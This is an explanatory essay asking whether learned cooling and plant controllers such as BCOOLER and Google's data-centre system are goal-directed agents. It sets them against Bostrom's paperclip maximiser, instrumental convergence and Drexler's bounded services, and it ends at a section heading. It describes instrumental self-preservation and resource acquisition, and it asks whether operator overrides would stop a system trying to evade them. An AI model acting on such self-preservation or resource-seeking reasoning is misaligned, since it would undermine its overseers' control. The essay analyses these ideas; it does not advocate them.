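# Trained control policies and goal-directed agents: why a data-centre or industrial controller need not be an agent

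## What a control policy, an agent and an optimiser are

An automatic controller reads sensors and adjusts machinery. Engineers usually write the rules that connect the two, but a computer can also learn them, by trial or from records of how the machinery behaved. One family of learning methods is reinforcement learning (RL), in which an algorithm scores behaviour with a number, the reward, and changes the controller to raise the score. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an RL controller called BCOOLER. DeepMind, Google and the building-management firm Trane built it to run chiller plants, the equipment that supplies large buildings with cold water, using less energy. Its makers call it an "agent".

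Writing about AI risk uses "agent" in a stronger sense, to mean something with a goal. The best-known example is the paperclip maximiser from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), an imagined machine far cleverer than any person, whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the earth and then parts of space over to producing them. BCOOLER also has a single quantity to minimise, a plant's energy use. Why it would not behave like the paperclip maximiser depends partly on facts about particular machines, but much of the puzzle comes from the words "agent" and "optimiser", which engineers and AI theorists use for quite different things.

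### The control loop

Meyn's *Control Systems and Reinforcement Learning* starts with the cruise control in a car, the thermostat in a refrigerator, and the program that stops a clothes dryer when the towels are dry. Sensors gather data, a computer works out the machine's condition from it, and an algorithm issues a command. The machine responds, the sensors take new readings, and the cycle repeats.

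A heating thermostat has about the simplest rule that will do the job. The course notes *Relay Control* write it as

$$
U_k=\begin{cases}U^{\max} & \text{if } T_k\le T^{SP}-d\\ U^{\min} & \text{if } T_k\ge T^{SP}+d\\ U_{k-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}
$$

where $T_k$ is the room temperature at reading $k$, $T^{SP}$ is the setpoint (the target temperature), $U_k$ is the command to the furnace, and $d$ is a margin, typically 0.5 to 1 °F in a home. Below the margin the furnace runs, above it the furnace stops, and in between the last command stands. This is already a policy in the sense that matters here: a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does.

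A large building runs many such loops at once, and each needs a setpoint. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) separates a regulatory layer, where thermostats and similar devices keep a measured value at its setpoint, from a supervisory layer above it that chooses the setpoints. For instance, a chiller's internal controller holds the chilled water at a given temperature. The supervisory controller chooses that temperature, waits while the equipment responds, reads the sensors and chooses again.

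Most chiller plants take their setpoints from a rule-based program, the Sequence of Operations, which engineers write from experience and basic physics. It determines when each piece of equipment runs and what target it receives. A typical rule lets the chilled water run warmer when the outdoor air is cool. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) notes that resetting the water temperature by the outdoor temperature is still common, and cites an old finding that a simple control law can come close to the optimum in chilled-water systems without storage. According to *ThermoLLM* (2026), a paper on building control, rules remain widely used because they are easy to read and install. Their weakness, according to Luo and colleagues, is that setpoints can be combined in an extremely large number of ways, and the best combination changes with the weather,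 the load and the condition of the equipment.

Model-predictive control uses a forecast instead of a rule. The controller uses a model of the plant to work out which sequence of future settings would best meet its objective, applies the first step, then measures again and replans. Replanning takes more computation, but it limits the effect of an inaccurate model or an unexpected disturbance. *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) describes a version that sets fan speeds and water flow in a data centre. Luo and colleagues object that the method requires someone to build and maintain a detailed physical model of every building. This is often true, but the data-centre controller learned a simple linear model from random, safe variations of its own settings, with little or no prior knowledge.

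A learned policy gets its mapping from data. Meyn writes that the dream of RL, in which an algorithm with no knowledge of physics or biology tunes itself into a superb controller, is surely out of reach in most applications. BCOOLER's makers, for example, used their knowledge of cooling plants to choose which measurements it would receive, and they started from an algorithm much like the one that already cooled Google's data centres. BCOOLER still runs the same loop as a thermostat, with more inputs and outputs. Every five minutes, it takes in 50 sensor readings and puts out 12 values, some of them setpoints and some commands to switch equipment on or off.

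### The Markov decision process

RL has its own vocabulary for this loop. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* quotes a complaint from an earlier paper that control engineers and machine-learning researchers formulate the same problem in radically different notation. Machine-learning researchers usually formulate it as a Markov decision process (MDP), which Sutton and Barto (2018) explain in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their widely used textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*.

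Time in an MDP runs in steps. At step $t$ the policy receives a state $S_t$, a description of the situation, and returns an action $A_t$. One step later, a reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$ arrive. A function $p(s',r\mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each next state $s'$ and reward $r$, given the current state $s$ and action $a$. These probabilities must not depend on anything earlier. This requirement, called the Markov property, applies to the description rather than to the world, so the state has to include whatever in the past still affects what happens next. Room temperature alone would not be enough for the thermostat above, because inside the margin the furnace can be on or off at the same reading. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their 50 readings may not have the property either, but they still call them a "state", as most applied work does.

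Formally, a policy is a function $\pi(a\mid s)$ that gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. A policy can be a table of stored answers, a neural network, or a program that computes each answer from scratch, because the definition does not specify how the mapping is produced.

The reward is always a single number. For BCOOLER, it is the negative of the energy the plant used during the five-minute step. An idle plant would maximise this reward, so the developers added limits on the settings and on the sensor readings that followed.

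What RL maximises is not the next reward but a sum of future rewards, the return:

$$
G_t = R_{t+1}+\gamma R_{t+2}+\gamma^2 R_{t+3}+\cdots=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R_{t+k+1}
$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and determines how much later rewards count. Since the future is uncertain, the objective is to maximise the expected return, the average of $G_t$ over everything that could happen under the policy. At $\gamma=0$ only the next reward counts, and the textbook calls this objective myopic. With five-minute steps, a reward two hours ahead has about 9 per cent of the weight of an immediate one if $\gamma=0.9$, and about 79 per cent if $\gamma=0.99$.

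Another way to limit the sum is to cut it off. With a horizon of $T$ steps, the expected return becomes

$$
E_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t r_t\right]
$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$ and $E_\pi$ is the average when policy $\pi$ selects the actions. BCOOLER's makers train its energy predictions this way, with $\gamma=1$ and a fixed look-ahead window, partly because facility managers find a window easier to understand than discounting. Energy that the plant uses after the window closes contributes nothing to the score of an action taken now. The horizon is a property of the objective, and it has nothing to do with how long the equipment stays in service: a controller could run for ten years on a horizon of a few hours.

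### Three meanings of "optimiser"

People call a training algorithm an optimiser because it improves a policy. It scores the policy's behaviour, or records of an earlier policy's behaviour, and changes the policy to try to raise the score. Spam filters are trained in a similar way. The training program adjusts the filter until it makes fewer mistakes on old mail. The filter then uses the result of those adjustments to sort new mail, and it doesn't get better at this unless someone retrains it.

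"Optimiser" can also mean a policy that searches at run time, comparing candidate actions by their predicted results. A satellite navigation unit does this when it compares routes to a destination and returns the quickest. Model-predictive control searches over sequences of settings, while BCOOLER searches over single actions. At each step, BCOOLER samples 100,000 permitted combinations of settings, predicts the energy use of each, discards those that would probably break a constraint, and usually sends the plant the combination with the best score. A thermostat does not search, because it has one stored response for each situation.

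In the strongest sense of the word, an agent is a system that pursues an outcome across contexts. For example, if a woman's train to a job interview does not come, she might look for a bus, ring a friend with a car when the bus is full, and phone the firm to ask for a later slot when the friend is out. She pursues the same outcome throughout by different means, some of which nobody supplied in advance.

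The boundary between run-time search and this sort of pursuit is not sharp. When a road closes, the navigation unit finds another route, which is a new means to the same end. But it can only find routes along roads on its map, and it will never phone the friend. Cases differ in how wide a range of situations and means the steering covers.

A system can have some of these properties without the others. A training algorithm may produce a policy that only executes stored responses, and a program that nobody trained may search extensively, as older chess programs did. BCOOLER combines training with run-time search. Its makers retrain its networks every day on all the data so far, and the networks' predictions then guide the search. Even if engineers optimise a controller and the controller optimises energy use, the claim that low energy use is the controller's goal, as the interview is the traveller's,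 needs separate evidence, because training and search can both be present without such a goal.

### Two meanings of "agent"

The word "agent" can mislead in the same way. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains in a footnote that it uses "agent", "environment" and "action" instead of the engineering terms "controller", "plant" and "control signal" because the first three are meaningful to a wider audience. *Agents and Environments*, a section of an online AI textbook, uses "agent" even more broadly, and its examples include a worm, a lamp and a corporation. An RL agent is whatever selects the actions, so BCOOLER and a thermostat both qualify.

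*Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything that an RL agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, including a robot's motors and sensors and the calculation of the reward. By that rule, the agent in BCOOLER is only the program that turns readings into settings, and the chillers, pumps and building-management system are part of the environment.

The textbook's "reward hypothesis" is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In this formal sense, a goal is the quantity that defines the learning task. This definition does not establish whether training leaves anything inside the finished policy that works as a goal. For example, writing down an MDP for the thermostat, with a reward for keeping the room near 68 °F, would not change the device.

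A goal-directed agent steers towards an outcome across varied contexts and finds new means when the old ones fail. A service-style policy, by contrast, performs one bounded task through fixed inputs and outputs and pursues nothing beyond it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as made up of services of this type, with agents as just one class of product among them. The terms "policy" and "controller" can apply to either kind of system, so calling a program by one of these names does not settle whether it is an agent.

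### The paperclip maximiser and instrumental convergence

Bostrom uses paperclips to make two points in the 2003 paper. He first argues that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal could be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. He later describes how a well-meaning team might accidentally create such a mind by making a serious mistake in designing a superintelligence's goal system. It would convert first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

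Both passages concern superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, does not qualify. Bostrom says specialised superintelligences, able to think only about a restricted set of problems, may be feasible. He says a general one would be able to act on its own initiative and make its own plans, so "autonomous agent" may describe it better than "tool".

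The general argument behind the example came nine years later. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, opens with a warning against reading human drives into machines, as when people complain that a car did not want to start. He then defends two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. The instrumental convergence thesis says that certain intermediate aims would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He names five:

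- self-preservation
- keeping one's present final goals intact
- cognitive enhancement
- better technology
- the acquisition of resources

An aim of this sort is an instrumental goal: the agent seeks it because it helps with something else.

Bostrom's thesis comes with a condition about time, which appears in his argument for self-preservation but not in his statement of the thesis. He supposes that an agent has a final goal "that extends some way into the future". Such an agent can often do more for its goal if it still exists later, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. The argument does not apply to an agent whose goal concerns only the present moment.

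An agent with a modest goal can still have reasons to gather resources. In a footnote, Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, as long as checking used up nothing it valued and it expected no more from any other action. He accepts that a very high discount rate could discourage investment in new technology, but ordinary exponential discounting would not stop expansion, because it discounts the resources spent on a future space probe as well as the probe's gains.

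An agent's circumstances can still remove its reasons to acquire resources. If it lacks the technology to acquire them easily or to turn them into anything useful, getting more may often not be worth the effort. There may also be none left to take if it arrives late among equally powerful competitors.

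## What deployed cooling and plant controllers do

Whether Bostrom's argument applies to a cooling controller depends first on what the controller computes at each step and what it can change. Engineers have published enough about a few working systems to answer both questions at least roughly.

### Google's data centres

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes two systems that DeepMind and Google built to cut the energy spent on cooling servers. The first, from 2016, only made recommendations, which operators checked and carried out by hand. The operators said they had learned some useful practices from it, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but that following its recommendations took too much work. The second, which Google announced in 2018, sends its settings directly to the plant while operators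 supervise.

Every five minutes, the 2018 system reads thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the program picks the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that satisfies its safety constraints. The program is therefore searching at run time, among billions of possible combinations.

At launch, the plant used 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling than it had before AI control. Nine months later, the saving was about 30 per cent. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to extra training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million over roughly the same period. That is plausible, but the parallel trends don't show how much of the improvement came from more data and how much from software fixes or changes to the plant. The savings are also measured against the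 plant's own past performance, not against another controller running at the same time.

These are the company's own figures. According to Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, Lazic and colleagues objected in 2018 that an earlier Google claim, of a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy in 2016, lacked peer review and reproducibility. Lazic and colleagues documented a 17.9 per cent reduction in cost from using model-predictive control at Google's data centres. A cut in energy is not directly comparable with a cut in cost, but a double-digit saving evidently does not require a neural network.

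Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms that are supposed to keep the 2018 system within bounds:

- The program estimates its confidence in each possible action and drops those with low confidence.
- Two layers of software verify each action. The cloud program checks it against constraints that the operators wrote, and the local control system checks it again against its own.
- The cloud program and the plant stay in constant communication.
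- Software monitors the system continuously for violations of the safety constraints.
- After a violation, the plant switches automatically to a neutral state.
- The switch is gradual, so that the equipment does not jump from one setting to another.
- The ordinary rules and heuristics remain available as a backup.
- Operators can override the system at any time, and their commands take precedence.

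The engineers also restricted the system to a narrower operating range than they might have, giving up some savings for safety. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured. All these measures guard against a controller that makes mistakes, but it is unclear whether they would stop one that tried to get around them.

Gamble and Gao never call the system reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues use the term for BCOOLER, whose core algorithm is similar. The label matters less to the question of agency than the procedure, which is broadly the same for both systems. BCOOLER's task was harder in some respects. It controlled several chillers, which meant more possible actions and constraints, and cooling demand in a commercial building changes with the number of people inside, whereas demand in a Google data centre is fairly stable.

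### How BCOOLER makes one choice

According to its published account, BCOOLER has only twelve outputs, all of them ordinary plant settings. They include a water temperature for each of three chillers (between 40 and 52°F), the flow of the water that carries heat away from the chillers, and the number of pumps and cooling towers to run.

The program first lists candidates, each a full set of twelve values. Even with only four values for each adjustable quantity, there would be about 10 million combinations. The program applies 59 limits on the settings as it builds the list, which removes most combinations and guarantees that every proposal respects the limits. It also samples more densely near the current settings, so that most candidates are small adjustments and a few are large ones. About 100,000 candidates remain.

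BCOOLER then uses ten neural networks to predict what each candidate would do. The networks have the same design, but they started from different random weights and were trained on the same data in different orders. Each network takes the 50 sensor readings and the 12 values of a candidate, and returns 25 numbers. One is the energy use, and the other 24 correspond to constraints on later sensor readings, such as a rule that a certain water temperature must stay at or below 45°F. For that rule, the network predicts the highest temperature over the next 15 minutes. Together, the ten networks are BCOOLER's world model, the part of a system that predicts what follows from its actions.

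The ten predictions usually differ a little. Their mean serves as the estimate and their standard deviation as a measure of uncertainty, since the networks tend to agree about situations that are common in the data and to disagree about rare ones. If $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation for a constrained reading with upper limit $u$, a candidate stays on the list only if

$$
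\mu_c+\alpha\,\sigma_c\le u
$$

Among the survivors, the program normally picks the candidate with the lowest value of

$$
\mu_E+\alpha\,\sigma_E
$$

where $\mu_E$ and $\sigma_E$ are the mean and standard deviation of the predicted energy use. The weight $\alpha$ sets how heavily uncertainty counts against a candidate, and Luo and colleagues set it to 1.

Here is one choice among three candidates, with invented numbers and a temperature limit of 45°F:

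| Candidate | Predicted power (kW) | Predicted peak temperature (°F) | Temperature plus uncertainty (°F) | Power plus uncertainty (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 410 ± 10 | 44.2 ± 0.3 | 44.5 | 420 |
| B | 380 ± 15 | 44.9 ± 0.4 | 45.3 | excluded |
| C | 395 ± 30 | 44.0 ± 0.3 | 44.3 | 425 |

B has the lowest predicted power, and its estimated temperature is just inside the limit. Adding the uncertainty raises that temperature to 45.3°F, over the limit, so the program drops B. C would probably use 15 kW less than A, but the networks' predictions vary much more for C. After the penalty for that variation, A's figure is 5 kW lower than C's, so the program sends A to the plant.

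The program explores on about one step in twenty. On those steps it subtracts the uncertainty from the predicted power, which gives C a score of 365 and A 400, and chooses at random with the odds favouring the lower score, here C. Exploration uses some extra energy when the guess turns out badly, but it supplies data about settings that the records barely cover.

The learned part of BCOOLER handles only decisions that need between 5 and 15 minutes of foresight, because Luo and colleagues took decisions with longer horizons out of the learning problem. For example, a chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before turning one off, a controller has to predict whether the others can carry the load for that long. Hand-written rules make this decision. The order in which the chillers take turns has effects that play out over weeks, so Luo and colleagues left it out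 of BCOOLER's control altogether.

### Why this is not planning

BCOOLER compares 100,000 actions rather than plans because of how the engineers make its training examples. Each example pairs the sensor readings and settings at one moment in the records with the plant's average power use over the next 15 minutes. The recorded power includes the effects of two more choices that the controller in charge made during those 15 minutes.

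The prediction for candidate A is therefore roughly the power the plant would use if A took effect now and the later settings were the sort that past controllers usually chose. The program never compares alternatives for those later settings. Suppose that chilling the water hard now would use extra power but allow a pump to stop ten minutes later, saving more. Model-predictive control could find this saving because it compares sequences of settings. BCOOLER's search would find it only if past controllers had often stopped the pump after chilling the water hard, because otherwise the saving would not show up in the data.

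Daily retraining complicates this because each day's choices become training data for the next version of the networks, whose choices become data in turn. Luo and colleagues call this a form of policy iteration "directly on the real system". Policy iteration is a standard method that alternates between estimating how well the current policy performs and switching to actions that look better by that estimate. Over many rounds, this process could build up a sequence of settings that no single search had covered, as long as the benefit of each step appeared within 15 minutes.

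BCOOLER is retrained over time, so the same readings could lead to different settings a week later. But engineers run the training program, and every version chooses from the same twelve kinds of setting. A month of operation yields only about 10,000 training examples. Whether retraining can create incentives of its own is a separate question.

### BCOOLER's trials

Luo and colleagues tested BCOOLER for three months at each of two sites, a university chiller plant that served several buildings and a complex with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. BCOOLER and the existing rule-based program controlled the plant on alternate days, so that both ran in similar weather and under similar weekly patterns of use. The researchers discarded the first two hours after each handover, because the plant was still responding to the previous controller. They grouped the remaining hours by outdoor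 temperature and cooling load, and compared the two controllers only within each group.

BCOOLER used about 9 per cent less energy than the rule-based program at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, and it broke the limits on sensor readings at about the same rate. Comparing the two programs in a trial gives better evidence than a comparison with last year's bills. Trane had tuned the rule-based program before the trial, so the saving over an average plant might be larger. But both trials took place between the warm and cold seasons, and BCOOLER saved least when the weather was hot and the load high. Its makers suggest that a controller has few options when machines are running near full capacity.

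Some of the saving came from a trade-off between two kinds of machine. Cooling towers get rid of the heat that chillers extract. If the towers work harder, they supply the chillers with cooler water, and the chillers need less power. In the hours that the researchers compared, the rule-based program kept this water at one temperature, while BCOOLER adjusted the temperature to conditions and kept the water cooler on average.

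Another improvement came from compensating for a difference between two sensors. A chiller's internal sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe, where the limit of 45°F applied. When the chiller was set to 45°F, the main sensor read 43°F, so the water was colder than necessary. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main sensor's reading to 45°F. Luo and colleagues write that BCOOLER was able to "understand" that this was acceptable. The procedure described above can produce this behaviour without any representation of sensors or faults, because the networks predicted the main sensor's reading from the chiller's setting, and in the data a setting of 47°F went with a reading of 45°F. If the main sensor had been the faulty one, the same procedure would have kept its reading within the limit, whatever the water's actual temperature.

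### What went wrong

The first serious problem was that the networks' predictions hardly depended on the actions. The rule-based program was deterministic and had used many of the same settings throughout the records, so a network could predict energy use quite well from the weather and the load alone. But it predicted almost the same energy use for every candidate action, so searching 100,000 of them was little better than picking one at random.

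Luo and colleagues detected this with tests based on what engineers already knew about chiller plants. For example, at a load of about 200 tons (a ton of cooling is roughly 3.5 kW), two chillers use more energy than one, but at 800 tons they use less. The team changed the number of chillers in a recorded situation and checked whether the predicted energy use moved in the right direction. In early versions it did not move at all. They then reduced the inputs from 176 available readings to 50 and gave different groups of predictions their own inputs. They accepted that this sometimes made the average error worse.

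Even so, BCOOLER's networks did not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use. One remedy was to train them only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, which covered more varied settings, even though the rule-based program had produced about ten times as much data. The networks had to learn only the short-term effects of a few machines, but this still took domain experts, hand-made tests and a change of training data.

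The plant also changed during operation. Dirt and mineral deposits made the chillers less efficient over months, and cleaning restored their efficiency at once. Sensor readings drifted, then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. Some sensors got stuck on one value or reported in different units from the constraints that used their readings. A policy trained on last month's data could therefore be wrong this month.

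The constraints were also hard to specify. Facility managers could tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to express every limit mathematically. Some of the limits they supplied contradicted each other, so at certain steps no candidate satisfied them all. At other times, the constraints prevented BCOOLER from choosing settings that the rule-based program used routinely. The developers found these cases by comparing the two controllers' decisions, and worked with Trane to relax the limits.

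If no candidate remained, or if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than the permitted amount, control reverted to the rule-based program. Someone at Trane then had to flip a switch before BCOOLER could resume. In the published account, BCOOLER fails by predicting badly, running out of permitted options, or breaching a limit. These are all faults in doing the assigned job, and none involves pursuing another aim.

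### Controllers that do not search

Run-time search is only one way to build a learned controller. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a neural network that takes in sensor readings and returns the settings directly. "Offline" means that the training used only existing records, with no trial and error on the plant. Their controller ran air-cooling units in two server rooms of a large commercial data centre in China during 2024, for more than 2,000 hours in total. Each unit has a fan and a cold-water valve, so a room with eleven units needs 22 values. The reward was

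$$
r=r_0-\beta_1\sum_m f_m^3-\beta_2\sum_n \ln\!\left(1+e^{T_n-\rho_T}\right)-\beta_3\sum_m o_m-\beta_4\sum_m \ln\!\left(1+e^{L_m-\rho_L}\right)
$$

where $f_m$ and $o_m$ are the fan speed and valve opening of unit $m$, $T_n$ is the air temperature at sensor $n$ on the cold side of the servers, and $L_m$ is the temperature of the air leaving unit $m$. The thresholds $\rho_T$ and $\rho_L$ mark temperatures that the air should not exceed, the $\beta$ terms are weights, and $r_0$ is a constant that keeps the reward positive. Each logarithm is close to zero when the temperature is well below its threshold and rises steadily above it.

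Fan power grows with the cube of speed, which is why the first sum contains $f_m^3$. Two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed, for roughly a quarter of the power. Google's operators learned from their recommendation system to spread the load over more equipment, which fits this relationship.

Zhan and colleagues' reward weighs overheating against energy use, whereas Luo and colleagues' BCOOLER discards any action that it predicts will break a limit. Luo and colleagues avoided penalties because they found it very hard to get people to say how large the penalty for a violation should be. Zhan and colleagues also penalised the policy during training for straying from recorded actions. They trained it with a model of heat flow whose forward and backward predictions had to agree, since the underlying physical laws work the same in both directions of time. These restraints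 shaped the network before installation, and the finished policy does not compare alternatives when it runs.

The data centre's operator let the controller run four of the eleven cooling units in a room, then six, then all of them. Zhan and colleagues report that the cooling units used 14 to 21 per cent less energy, relative to the servers' energy use, than they did under conventional controllers, with no safety violations. The comparison was weaker than BCOOLER's alternating days because it matched separate periods with similar server loads. The largest savings come from comparing autumn runs with conventional control in May. The measure also excludes the chillers that supply the cooling units. The learned policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly further, so it may have shifted some of the energy use to equipment that was not measured.

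Two of the other learning methods tested on a small rig with 22 servers kept energy use down but let the air get too warm. Improving one quantity at the expense of another is a familiar failure of optimisation, and here it was confined to the cooling task.

Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller that sets only how much air fans supply to the servers. It has run in a pilot at one data-centre region since 2021. The training program starts from recorded conditions, tries many airflow settings in a physics-based simulator, and keeps those with the best results as examples for the policy to reproduce. The deployed policy maps conditions to a setting without comparing alternatives. Meta reports average reductions of 20 per cent in fan energy and 4 per cent in water use, and was extending the method to its other existing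 data centres in 2024.

BCOOLER compares alternatives in the building every five minutes, while Meta's training program compares them in advance. Either way, the fan receives a number and changes speed, so the difference may not matter to how it operates. Knowing whether a controller searches at run time therefore helps explain how it reaches its output, but that alone isn't enough to determine how far its influence extends.

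### Chemical and gas plants

Industrial plants are a harder test of reliability than office cooling. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, announced that a reinforcement-learning program had run a distillation column at a JSR chemical plant for 35 consecutive days. The column separates two substances with similar boiling points. The program had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could upset the process by changing the air temperature. Conventional controllers had not managed this, so experienced operators had set the valves by hand.

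Yokogawa's engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the program there. They then checked its decisions against past operating data and live data, and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its instructions. The program controlled the valves only after these checks. The plant kept its existing interlocks, which block an operation unless certain conditions hold, and the team prepared responses in case the AI system malfunctioned.

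Yokogawa (2023) reports that the plant, by then under ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system after nearly a year of operation. Yokogawa, which sells the system, says steam use and carbon dioxide emissions were 40 per cent lower than under the earlier manual control. The same control model also continued to work after a maintenance shutdown in which engineers modified the plant. Feedback alone gives a controller some robustness of this sort, even if the controller is not a goal-directed agent. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm after someone opens a window because it responds to the temperature, and it needs no information about the window to do so.

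Yokogawa (2025) used the language of agency more freely for a more recent deployment, announcing that "multiple autonomous control AI agents" were working at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. They control the removal of acid gases, which uses a chemical called amine. According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the agents were trained in a simulator, introduced in three phases, and connected to the plant's existing safety functions. *Yokogawa Electric Deploys AI Solution at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant* (Cook, 2025) gives reductions of 10 to 15 per cent in amine and steam and about 5 per cent in power. A detailed evaluation was still under way when the deployment was announced.

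These controllers are agents in the textbook's sense of programs that select actions. "Autonomous" also means something narrower here than in Bostrom's paper. Yokogawa defines autonomous control AI as AI that independently works out the best control method and can handle, "to a certain extent", situations it has not encountered before. Both properties concern the control task, and the definition does not mention aims outside it.

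Yokogawa and Meta depended on simulators for training. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists reliance on accurate simulators among the limits on what reinforcement learning has achieved. BCOOLER and the controller of Zhan and colleagues are partial exceptions, since their makers had no accurate simulator and used records from the plants themselves. Both teams had to do extra work to stop the policies from relying on predictions about settings that the records did not cover.

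### Why resource-seeking is absent from these records

None of these accounts reports a controller that tried to gain wider permissions, acquire more equipment or avoid being switched off. Meta's policy and the one in the Chinese data centre can be described reasonably well as fixed functions that do not search. Google's system and BCOOLER, however, compare large numbers of actions as they run and change as new data comes in, so that description cannot explain the absence of such reports in every case.

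The limits on what they search are a better explanation. Every candidate that BCOOLER considers is a set of twelve plant settings. The candidates don't include requesting another chiller, disabling the operator's switch, or any action that would obviously lead to either. Each candidate's score also counts only the next 15 minutes of energy use, so an operator's plan to turn BCOOLER off in an hour wouldn't change it. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation requires a goal that extends into the future and some means of acting on it, and BCOOLER has very little of either at run time.

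The absence of resource-seeking is weak evidence about whether these controllers have goals. A controller that did have a drive to accumulate resources could do little through BCOOLER's twelve outputs except adjust water temperatures and pumps, so its records might look much like BCOOLER's. Luo and colleagues measured energy use and constraint violations, which suited their purpose, but nobody ran a test that would distinguish the two controllers.

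Published evidence on deployed controllers is also thin, and much of it comes from companies describing their own products. These companies have less reason to publish their failures than their savings. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, examined 28 studies of data-centre control and found that 18 had tested their methods only in simulation, while five had reached physical hardware or a working facility. One person classified the studies from their abstracts, so the counts may not be exact, but a large majority of published controllers have evidently never run a real plant.

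The field records show that a controller with a short list of outputs and, in BCOOLER's case, a 15-minute horizon can save a good deal of energy or run a column that used to need a skilled operator. They provide little evidence about a system that could also write code, order parts or message the operators, because none of these controllers could do any of these things.

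## Arguments that competence does not require goals

The controllers described so far may be harmless simply because they can do so little. Several writers have argued more broadly that a system can be far better at its work than any person without having goals of the kind Bostrom describes. If they are right, the safety of a cooling controller would not depend entirely on its short list of outputs.

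### Tools and services

Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell made an early version of this argument in 2012. He contrasted agents with "tool AI", software that shows its answer to a person, who then decides what to do. The usual example was Google Maps, which plans a route but does not drive the car. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose institute Karnofsky was criticising, replied that a far more general planner would still need designers who could work out the real-world consequences of its equations. One reason to agree is that a plan may be too complicated for anyone to check, and if the user follows it blindly, the result is much the same as if the software had acted alone.

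Google's first cooling system was a tool in this sense because it only made recommendations, but its 2018 successor, which controlled the plant directly, was not. Software probably doesn't gain a goal by being connected to a plant, so Karnofsky's distinction seems to be more about human supervision than about what a system pursues.

Drexler based his distinction on the task instead. His argument is roughly this:

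1. More or less any level of intelligence can go with any goal, including the goal of completing a task of limited scope and duration.
2. Instrumental goals such as self-preservation and resource acquisition help only with goals of indefinite scope and duration. For a bounded task, pursuing them would waste resources.
3. Practical tasks are nearly all bounded, or engineers can make them so.
4. Systems of any level of intelligence could therefore do nearly all useful work without having a reason to pursue instrumental goals.

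The first premise is Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis. Drexler finds Bostrom's statements carefully qualified, and objects mainly to readers who apply instrumental convergence to every intelligent system. His example is Google's translation program, whose task ends with the current sentence, however much intelligence the translation requires. Having more computers next year, or a guarantee of staying switched on, would not improve that translation.

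A narrow subject is not enough to bound a task, though. Drexler recalls Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, pointing out in about 1990 that a program whose only aim was to play the best possible game of chess could have a use for all accessible resources, because it could turn them into chess-playing machinery. Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips has a similar problem, because its goal includes no deadline and no penalty for the resources it uses to check. The chess program would have much less use for extra machinery if it had to move within three minutes on the processor it already had. By the same reasoning, the 15-minute window over which BCOOLER counts energy does much more to bound its task than the restriction to cooling.

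The third premise is about how people organise work. Users want a job done without undue cost or delay, and Drexler treats developing a service and providing it as separate jobs. A translation program therefore does not need to improve itself, because developers, or other services that help them, can do that. BCOOLER fits this pattern fairly well, because a separate training program updates its networks every day. Something like instrumental goals does appear in the economy as a whole, because useful software stays in use and firms that sell it can buy more computers. Drexler calls these tendencies tropisms, the word for a plant's growth towards light, and thinks it would be a mistake to infer from them that any single system has a will.

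Drexler also argues that strong optimisation can make a system safer. Engineers who optimise a vehicle for one job leave out whatever the job does not need, so a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. Likewise, an efficient translation program will be unable to plan a vehicle's path, because that ability would use computing power without improving translation. Developers could even set an artificially high penalty on computing power during training, to remove modelling and planning that the task does not require. The resulting program might lack the information to form a harmful plan. Luo and colleagues cut the number of BCOOLER's inputs for a different reason, but the cut also reduced what the networks could model.

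These arguments assume that the objective is bounded in space, time and scope, and that it penalises resource use and side effects. Developers have to create those conditions. BCOOLER's reward is based only on energy use, so the constraints have to limit side effects.

### When services add up to an agent

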